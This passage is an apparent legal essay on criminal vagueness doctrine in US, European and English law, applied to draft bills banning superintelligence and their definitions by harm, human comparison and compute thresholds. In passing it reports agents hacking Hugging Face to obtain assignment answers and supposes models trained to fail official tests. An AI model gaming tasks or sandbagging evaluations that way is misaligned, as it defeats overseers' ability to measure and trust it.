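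The government also warned that dozens of other laws use phrases such as "substantial risk". Scalia replied that almost all of them concern the risk created by what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion, and that he had no general doubt about their validity. A jury applying such a law may find the case difficult, but it can consider what actually happened, such as how fast a man drove, how wet the road was and how many people were crossing it. Reckless endangerment laws should therefore survive a vagueness challenge.

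Two other justices would have ruled for Johnson without striking down the residual clause. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that a stored shotgun threatens nobody until its owner decides to do something else with it, so the danger is too remote from the crime of possession. His argument is close to von Hirsch's concern about remote harms, though Thomas was interpreting one statute, not proposing a limit on what Congress may punish. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, and SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA’s residual clause as vague* (2015) quotes his charge that the majority was "transforming vagueness doctrine". He would have had judges look at what Johnson actually did.

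The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Humanitarian Law Project*. If a law can be void even though it clearly covers some conduct, a person whose conduct is clearly covered might be able to challenge it. The Congressional Research Service calls the case law "not entirely clear". Courts still usually begin with the facts of the case before them, especially when no constitutional right such as free speech is involved. A defendant whose conduct is plainly covered will probably lose the challenge unless the law is as vague as the residual clause was.

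### After *Johnson*

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) concerned a man facing deportation after two burglary convictions. The statute covered any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. The U.S. Supreme Court found the same two faults as in *Johnson*. The statute made judges imagine an ordinary case of the crime, and it left the threshold of risk unclear. Deportation is a civil matter, but the Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that Justice Elena Kagan did not allow the government a more permissive test for that reason. The case also shows that a law using the words "substantial risk" can be too vague, depending on what the judge has to measure.

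*Davis* concerned longer sentences for using a gun in a "crime of violence". The jury was trying that crime, so it could easily have considered what the defendants had done. The government asked the Court to read the law as depending on their actual conduct, but the justices refused by five votes to four (Washington Legal Foundation, 2019). The majority read the wording as referring to a type of offence, not to anyone's particular conduct. The Court had been willing to narrow the law in *Skilling*, but it would not save this one with a reading that could make more people guilty, so legislators who want a test based on actual conduct have to write one.

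The Court had a chance to say more about vagueness in 2026. Federal law forbids an "unlawful user" of drugs to possess a gun, and prosecutors charged Ali Hemani because he used marijuana about every other day. His brief first argued that nobody could tell how much drug use makes someone a user. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hemani* (2026), decided on 18 June, he won instead under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. The justices described their ruling as narrow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026).

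Joel Johnson thinks vagueness was the real problem. In an article excerpted in Pepperdine Caruso School of Law's *A Victory for the Defendant in United States v. Hemani*, he points out that the government kept changing its definition of "user". It first meant anyone who had taken a drug in the past year, then someone with a pattern of use, and then someone with a habit. Justice Neil Gorsuch criticised these changes at the hearing but did not expressly mention vagueness in his opinion. The case therefore does not change the test for vagueness, though it suggests that several justices dislike a criminal law when prosecutors can't decide what it covers.

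### Article 7 in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights applies a more forgiving test. Under Article 7, people must be able to tell from a law's wording, if necessary with the help of the courts' interpretation, what will make them guilty. Courts must not extend a crime by analogy to things it does not cover. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), Greece had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after he called on the wife of a local church cantor and talked to her about religion. The statute's definition was broad and open-ended, but the Court found no breach of Article 7 because a body of published Greek rulings had made the meaning clear enough. It did find that the conviction violated his freedom of religion.

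The Court went further in *Cantoni v. France* (1996). A supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C, which France treated as medicines that only pharmacists could sell. The Court found the law clear enough, even though its definition of a medicine was general and lower courts had disagreed about particular products. It held that a law can be foreseeable even if a person needs legal advice to understand it, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in judging the risks of their work. With good advice, the manager would have known that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

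This is a rather low standard, because a cautious lawyer could warn a manager that he may be prosecuted under almost any loosely worded offence, without being able to tell him what is legal. *Cantoni* is easier to accept because France's highest court had already ruled on similar products, so a lawyer could consult those rulings. A new offence has no such rulings, so its wording has to be clearer.

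The Court has been stricter when judges presume elements of an offence instead of requiring proof, even if the statute defines those elements clearly. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because he had used a messaging app called ByLock. The European Court found a breach of Article 7 because the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the knowledge and intent that the statute required.

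### English judges and vague crimes

English courts have applied these standards to very old offences. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), one man had posted hundreds of racist letters and packages to individuals. Another, Harry Goldstein, had posted salt to a friend as a joke about the anthrax scare. The salt leaked, and a sorting office had to be evacuated. Prosecutors charged both men with public nuisance, then a judge-made crime that had long covered many kinds of conduct.

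Lord Bingham, the senior judge, set out the principle that nobody should be punished unless the law was clear enough for them to know, before they acted, what it forbade. The House of Lords decided that public nuisance passed this test, but only if courts kept to its proper definition without extending it. That definition required an injury to the public as a whole, so separate letters to separate people did not qualify, however many there were. Goldstein won because he had no reason to know that the salt would escape.

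In *R v Misra* (2004), a jury convicted two doctors of manslaughter by gross negligence for failing to treat an infection that killed a young man after a routine knee operation. The doctors argued that the offence was circular, because the jury had to ask whether their negligence was bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the law required a duty of care, a breach, a risk of death and a death caused by the breach, and that the jury then decided as a question of fact whether the negligence was gross.

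The answer is not wholly convincing, since two juries could hear the same evidence and honestly disagree about what counts as "gross". But the other requirements exclude nearly all careless people before the jury has to decide that question. A vague element is much easier to tolerate in an offence that also requires a patient's death than in one where most of the case depends on the vague element.

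### What can a British court do with an unclear Act?

American judges can refuse to enforce a vague statute, but British judges can't, because Parliament is sovereign and the courts must apply its Acts. If a criminal provision is still truly doubtful after a British court has applied the ordinary rules of interpretation, the court should prefer the meaning that favours the defendant.

Section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 goes further, requiring courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights, including Article 7, so far as possible. They can depart a long way from the natural meaning of the words, as the House of Lords did in *Sheldrake* when it lightened the burden on people accused of belonging to a banned organisation. But they can't contradict a fundamental feature of the legislation they are interpreting or add a detailed scheme that Parliament didn't write.

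If interpretation fails, the higher courts can declare the Act incompatible with the Convention under section 4, but a Crown Court trial judge cannot. A declaration puts political pressure on the government, which usually changes the law. However, the Act stays in force and the conviction is not automatically overturned. The defendant could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but this often takes years, and the defendant might be in prison throughout.

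British defendants therefore depend heavily on how Parliament words a crime. A sympathetic court may narrow a bad definition, but people who want to obey the law have to act before they know whether it will.

### Letting officials fill in a crime

A legislature can make a broad crime clearer by letting officials add the details later. For example, a published list of banned chemicals is easier to follow than a general ban on dangerous ones. However, unelected officials may then decide what people can be imprisoned for.

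American law lets officials help define a crime, within limits. Congress must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had been convicted over the manufacture of the drug Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration had banned temporarily without waiting for the usual procedure. They argued that Congress must give stricter guidance when officials help define a crime. The Supreme Court left that question open because the guidance was good enough even under a stricter standard. Officials had to find an imminent danger to public safety, consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to health, and publish a notice 30 days in advance. The ban would expire unless they completed the full procedure. Congress itself had made it a crime to manufacture controlled drugs and had set the penalties.

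Some justices want a stricter test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court let the attorney general decide how registration requirements applied to people convicted of sex offences before Congress passed the relevant Act. Justice Gorsuch dissented, objecting that this allowed the nation's chief prosecutor to write the criminal code he enforced. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned charges that fund phone and internet subsidies, the Court kept the intelligible-principle test by six votes to three. Congress can probably still let an agency fill in the details of a crime if it gives the agency guidance as specific as it gave in *Touby*.

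Parliament faces no comparable constitutional limit. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers can add a drug to the controlled list if both Houses approve. They must first consult an expert council but don't have to follow its advice. In 2023 the government made it an offence to possess nitrous oxide in order to inhale it for its effects, although the council had recommended against controlling it under the Act.

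British courts can, however, quash regulations that go beyond what the Act behind them allows. In 2022 Parliament let ministers define "serious disruption", the level of disruption at which police may impose conditions on a protest. People who knowingly break those conditions commit a crime. The home secretary then made regulations under which anything "more than minor" could count as serious, and both Houses approved them. The campaign group Liberty challenged the regulations, and in May 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that they were unlawful, because "serious" in the Act could not mean "more than minor".

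That protection depends on the Act containing a word with some definite meaning. The judges could see that the minister's definition did not fit the word "serious". If Parliament had let ministers restrict any protest they considered undesirable, Liberty would have had a much weaker case.

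## Can superintelligence be defined clearly enough for a criminal court?

Judges could hold a minister to the word "serious" because people already know roughly what it means. They would have much less guidance on the meaning of "superintelligence". ControlAI, which helped Sobel propose an amendment allowing ministers to shut down data centres in an emergency, suggested that this could be the first time any law had defined the term. A court trying the example lab's directors would therefore depend almost entirely on the definition in the statute.

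Legislators can define superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state, by comparing its abilities with people's, or by listing precursors that developers would probably need to build it. ControlAI's draft combines a definition based on harm to the state with a set of precursors. Sanders and Casar rely mainly on a comparison with people and add a compute limit and their own precursors.

### A system that could defeat the state

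Under section 3 of the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police enables it to do serious damage to Britain's national security.

A jury applying this test would not have to decide how clever a machine was. English law also already uses the concept of serious damage to national security. Under section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a hacker who causes such damage, or creates a significant risk of it, can go to prison for life.

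The list of verbs causes more trouble because "circumvent" requires far less than the ability to take over the country, which is what most people would picture. A burglar who avoids a patrol has circumvented the police. A model that could steal military secrets without the intelligence services noticing would arguably circumvent them, and the theft could seriously damage national security. The draft is unclear about whether a system must be able to get past all four authorities or only one. It also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so a powerful hacking tool under a criminal's control might qualify.

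Sobel's data-centre amendment is narrower in that respect, covering AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". No jury could reliably decide whether a model was able to upend international stability. But the amendment concerns a last-resort power to switch off machines, and loose wording is easier to accept there than in an offence that carries life imprisonment.

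Developers would struggle to tell whether a model met section 3, because that depends on how good the state's defences are, and those are mostly secret. A model might meet it in January but not in March because officials had repaired a weakness in their networks. Developers could not test a model against those networks without permission, since that would be a crime. Prosecutors might have to drop a case to avoid revealing the weakness in court.

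It is also hard to say what counts as one system. Axios reported that in the July 2026 incident, the thousand or so OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Suppose a thousand copies of a model could defeat the police together, but one copy could not. A prosecutor would argue that the copies are a single system, while the defence would argue that they are a thousand separate, harmless ones. Many copies working together may be the normal case. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who imagines superintelligence as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

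### Judging a machine nobody has built

In *Johnson*, the US Supreme Court objected to a law that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then decide whether it was risky enough. A jury could face a similar problem if it had to decide what the example lab's final run might have produced.

The intentional form of the British offence mostly avoids the problem of defining superintelligence. The prosecution has to prove that the lab's activities were "designed to develop" a superintelligent system or to facilitate its development, so the jury would look at the lab's emails, budgets and technical plans. A plan to build a system that could disable Britain's air defences would leave little doubt. The example lab plans to build a system that surpasses people at everything. A prosecutor could argue that this includes surpassing generals, spies and hackers, so the system could defeat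 the state. That inference seems fair, but the directors may never have made it themselves.

The reckless form is much closer to *Johnson*. The jury would have to imagine what the run might have produced, judge whether that system could have defeated the state, and then decide whether the chance was large enough to be the "substantial risk" that section 8 requires.

Section 8 concerns what a particular defendant did, like the endangerment laws that Justice Scalia thought were safe from this objection, so an American court might well uphold a similar clause. But jurors would find it much harder to judge the danger than in a case about driving fast on a wet road, because they have experience of cars but none of training runs that use 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The experts who might advise them also disagree about the danger by enormous factors.

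The presumption in section 8(2) would spare the jury some of this difficulty. The jury would then assess how well a model can hack or make money, which is easier to measure but may have little to do with whether it could defeat the state.

### Better than which people?

The American definition became narrower in September. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports that the full text requires a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system that matched people at a third of all tasks could meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

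Existing models very probably meet the earlier wording. AI systems have proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also translate, draft contracts and explain chemistry. Kolt cites a 2026 article in *Nature* whose title says that the evidence for human-level AI "is clear". Reason's complaint that the ban would criminalise today's AI therefore seems right about the September summary, which prohibited deploying such systems as well as developing them. Casar apparently does not want to ban today's AI. According to Roll Call, he said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

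Whether existing models meet the later wording depends on choices somebody still has to make. One is whom to compare the model with, since it may write better legal letters than most adults but worse ones than a good solicitor. Another is what help and time to allow that person, since a model may outperform someone working alone but not the same person with a computer and an afternoon. The count of tasks also depends on how they are grouped. A model that excels at all of mathematics excels in one domain if mathematics counts as a single domain, but in dozens if each branch counts separately. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A model could therefore beat people at most of the tasks researchers test and still do worse than them at most of the tasks people do at work.

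American courts accept technical terms in criminal laws when specialists understand them well enough. AI specialists do not agree on what "superintelligence" means, so developers could not settle its meaning by looking at how their field uses the word. Kolt quotes OpenAI's definition of its goal, artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most people in the field regard artificial general intelligence as an earlier stage than superintelligence, but OpenAI's definition of it is close to the American bill's definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

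This vagueness would give prosecutors a lot of discretion. Suppose three companies sell models of roughly equal ability, and the head of one has criticised the president. The government could choose the tasks that company's model does best and prosecute only that company. An official set of tests would make this harder. But a company could train its model to do badly on them, and AI systems have already largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025.

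The other half of the American definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It has much the same problems as section 3. The September summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, and a hostile prosecutor could stretch that phrase to cover a model that writes effective political attacks.

Comparing AI with people works much better as a legal test for a plan than for a finished system. If directors write that they intend to build AI that surpasses people at everything, nobody has to count tasks or choose which people to compare it with. The plan plainly falls within either version of the American definition, so the directors would probably lose a vagueness challenge.

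### Counting chips and operations

A resource can be a precursor under section 4 of ControlAI's draft only if it can be measured by quantity, capacity or throughput. Ministers would have to list compute as a precursor. The draft sets no limit on how much compute anyone may use, so it relies on suppliers' records.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each ran at half of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

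A court could apply these numbers almost as easily as a speed limit. Companies pay for computing by the hour, so they know roughly how much they have used. Some questions would remain, such as how to treat a lab that downloads a model another company trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁴ of its own. The total exceeds the American limit of 10²⁵, though neither developer exceeded it alone. Legislators can answer this in a sentence, as the European Union did when it based a threshold in its AI Act on the cumulative computation used to train a model.

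### Measuring dangerous skills

Skills are harder to define. Section 5 of ControlAI's draft defines hacking fairly clearly, but it defines the ability to acquire money much less clearly. That ability counts if the money is enough to buy "other resources", and almost any sum will buy something. The skill of developing high-risk technologies includes procuring vehicles capable of causing physical harm. A shopping assistant that could order a van without help might have that skill, though a sensible court would resist that conclusion. Ministers would describe each skill more fully in regulations, so the final wording could be better.

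Section 13(2) makes an improvement "material" if an expert would call it a "meaningful increase". This replaces one vague word with another and assumes that experts will agree. Suppose the example lab updates its flaw-finding model ten times, and each update adds one point to the model's score on a hacking test. An expert might find no single update meaningful, even though together they add ten points.

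Regulations could set a threshold score. A court would have to treat it as evidence but not as conclusive, so a lab that stayed below it could still be guilty. The draft defines "material improvement" only in section 13(2), and only "for the purposes of this section". The main offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life, uses the same term in sections 7 and 8, but the definition does not strictly apply there.

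Section 6 covers research aims. One is automated AI research, which includes using AI systems to design or manufacture specialised AI chips, so the offence could affect chip factories as well as laboratories. The draft defines this kind of precursor as an "objective", but section 14 punishes "activities falling within the description" of one. A court would probably take this to mean activities that pursue the objective, but nobody should face life imprisonment under wording that a court has to correct.

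### Numbering mistakes in the British draft

The mistakes in section 6 all seem to arise because a sentence that should have been subsection (2) appears as a paragraph of subsection (1), which puts the later numbers out by one. Subsection (3), which explains when an AI system acts with "material autonomy", therefore refers to itself instead of to the definition of automated research.

Subsection (5) contains a more serious error. It requires both Houses of Parliament to approve regulations made "under subsection (5)", but the power to add new research aims is in subsection (4), so the approval requirement, read literally, applies to nothing. Regulations adding new aims would then follow the negative procedure in section 39 and become law unless one of the Houses rejected them. A minister could create a new crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, without any vote in Parliament.

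Section 20(1) sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), which only requires ministers to review their assessment of the precautions. The offence of failing to take those precautions is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading that offence has no penalty. Section 18 refers to section 14(1), although section 14 has no subsections.

Sobel may have corrected these mistakes before he introduced the bill, and Parliament could easily do so later. Judges could also correct them, since the House of Lords held in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) that courts may fix an obvious drafting error if they are sure what Parliament meant. But Lord Nicholls warned that criminal statutes may call for a stricter reading, so a defendant might persuade a court to apply the literal wording.

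### Clearer rules are further from the harm

The most precise rules concern the conduct furthest from a catastrophe. Everyone can agree whether a training run has passed 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People have used both models without disaster. Developers who trained another model of that size under the treaty would be like the driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows he is safe.

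Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They set a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. That is a good reason to regulate large runs, but it does not show that a person who exceeds the limit has endangered anyone.

Definitions based on the harm have the opposite fault. Someone who knowingly builds a machine that could overthrow the state deserves severe punishment, but people will disagree about which machines could do it. If a law banned any AI that could cause human extinction, a company's lawyers would exploit that disagreement by hiring an expert to testify that its model could not. Legislators who ask campaigners exactly what to ban therefore need a more specific answer than "anything that could kill us all".

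Campaigners can reply that a slogan does not have to be as precise as a statute. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 had a simple name, but the law listed particular guns and features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. It also prohibited new magazines holding more than ten rounds.

That law also shows how a detailed list can fail. Many of the listed features had little to do with how deadly a gun was. Manufacturers removed them and kept selling very similar rifles, while some more powerful hunting rifles had been legal all along. An AI company could likewise stop a training run just short of 10²⁵ operations, or train its model to fail the official hacking test.

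Progress might also come from a method nobody had listed. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering. Within about four months, university researchers were adding a similar ability to existing models for less than $5,000, using too little compute for any plausible limit to have stopped them.

Some supporters of a ban would therefore forbid every other route to superintelligence, including undiscovered ones. They point to nuclear weapons, where governments closely control enriched uranium and plutonium, and some have bombed enrichment plants without waiting for agreement on the wording of a treaty.

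A catch-all like this might work between governments. If a president warns a rival that he will treat any new route to superintelligence as a threat, the rival can ask what he means. An engineer deciding whether to run an experiment has nobody to ask, and she might go to prison if she guesses wrong. The catch-all therefore belongs in a treaty, or in a minister's power to stop work, where misjudging it leads first to an order rather than a conviction.

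### Can better drafting solve the problem?

Numerical limits are the easiest way to fix a vague definition, but they soon become outdated. If better methods halved each year the compute needed for a given level of ability, in a little over three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues expect such improvements and would let the parties to the treaty change the thresholds.

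A domestic limit needs updating, and ministers can act much faster than a legislature. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers would need a vote in both Houses to add a precursor skill, but not to add a new kind of precursor resource or to write the precautions that developers must take. Failing to take those precautions would be a crime, so ministers could decide most of what that crime covers without a vote. California's legislators were more cautious in 2025, when they removed from their AI safety bill a power that would have let the attorney general change which developers it covered. This kept the decision with the legislature, which must now pass a new law whenever the definition goes out of date.

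One compromise would copy the temporary drug bans that the US Supreme Court considered in *Touby*. A minister could add a skill or lower a compute limit without waiting for Parliament, after publishing reasons and giving a period of notice, but the change would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved it.

Expert advice would make such changes better informed. Under the British draft, ministers must have regard to the best available scientific evidence about precursor skills, but they don't have to consult anyone independent. Sanders and Casar would create an advisory board of AI experts. Such a board could tell officials which tests measure hacking ability well, but expertise alone can't settle how much hacking ability is too much, because that depends partly on how much useful security work the public is willing to lose. Some of the best-informed experts also work for the companies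 the rules would restrict.

An advance ruling would be more helpful to the engineer who wants to know whether her experiment is legal. A company would describe a project to an official and get a binding answer before starting it. The American bill may allow something like this, since Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing advanced systems. ControlAI's draft has no such procedure, and English prosecutors could not provide one. In *R (Pretty) v DPP* (2001), the House of Lords held that the Director of Public Prosecutions had no power to promise not to prosecute a future crime.

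Advance rulings would still leave officials with the original uncertainty. An official who cannot tell whether a project is dangerous will usually refuse permission, because he or she would be blamed much less for a needless refusal than for a disaster. If the rulings stayed secret, companies would learn the real rules from private refusals, and outsiders could not check whether rivals were treated the same way. The department could reduce this problem by publishing its decisions with the trade secrets removed.

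The law could also require the prosecution to prove knowledge. This would work well with a numerical limit, because a director either knew that a run would exceed it or did not. It would also improve section 3, because if the prosecution had to prove that the directors intended to build a system able to defeat the state, or believed they were doing so, the jury would no longer have to work out what an unbuilt machine could have done. The lecturer with the outdated hacking model and the hospital statistician would both be safe from conviction.

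A knowledge requirement would also protect a director who sincerely thought superintelligence was a fantasy, however carelessly he ran his lab. That is tolerable only if a compute limit applies to the same training run. The requirement would do little to clarify the phrase "most domains or tasks", because nobody can know they have crossed a threshold that the law leaves undefined.

### The example lab under each definition

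The definitions give quite different results for the lab's four steps:

| Step | Could defeat the state | Better than people | Precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents compute | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Clear, but very remote |
| Trains the flaw-finding model | Unclear | Depends on its other abilities | Clear only for large improvements |
| Lets the model run its own experiments | Unclear | Depends on the model | Fairly clear if nobody approves the work |
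| Starts the final run | Arguable | Clear from the directors' stated aim | Clear if a compute limit applies |

A court could easily decide whether the lab had more than 16 chips, but no court could decide from a rental contract whether the lab would build something that could defeat the state or outperform people. The number of chips is a good basis for a duty to report but a poor one for a prison sentence, because it shows only what the lab might be able to do later.

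Section 3 does not give the flaw-finding model's lab fair warning, because the lab would have to guess how far "circumvent" extends and how good the state's secret defences are. The comparison with people would also make the model's legality depend, oddly, on how well it translated or wrote contracts, with hacking as only one skill among many. A precursor rule fits better, provided that officials publish a test and the law protects any lab below the threshold from prosecution. Even then, the rule would cover much harmless security work, so the usual penalty for a breach should be a fine.

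Only a precursor rule is useful for dealing with a lab that lets a model run its own experiments. To apply section 3, a jury would have to speculate about systems that the model had not yet designed. Comparing the model with people would lead the court to examine its capability, when the worry is that nobody is supervising it. Section 6 deals with supervision directly. A lab that approved nothing would know it was at risk, but a lab that approved some decisions would not know whether it had approved enough, because the draft does not explain what a "material stage" is. Official examples of what counts as one would help a good deal.

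The final run is the easiest to define, mainly because the directors have announced their aim. That announcement would probably convict them under the American definition, which compares the system with people, though perhaps not under section 3. Directors who wrote only that they hoped to improve their products could avoid both definitions, but they could not avoid a published compute limit so easily. The clearest charge would therefore be knowingly exceeding the limit without permission. That alone would prove only disobedience, which deserves a much shorter sentence than life. A court would have grounds for a far longer sentence if the prosecution also proved that the directors meant to build a system that surpassed people at everything and knew they might be unable to control it.
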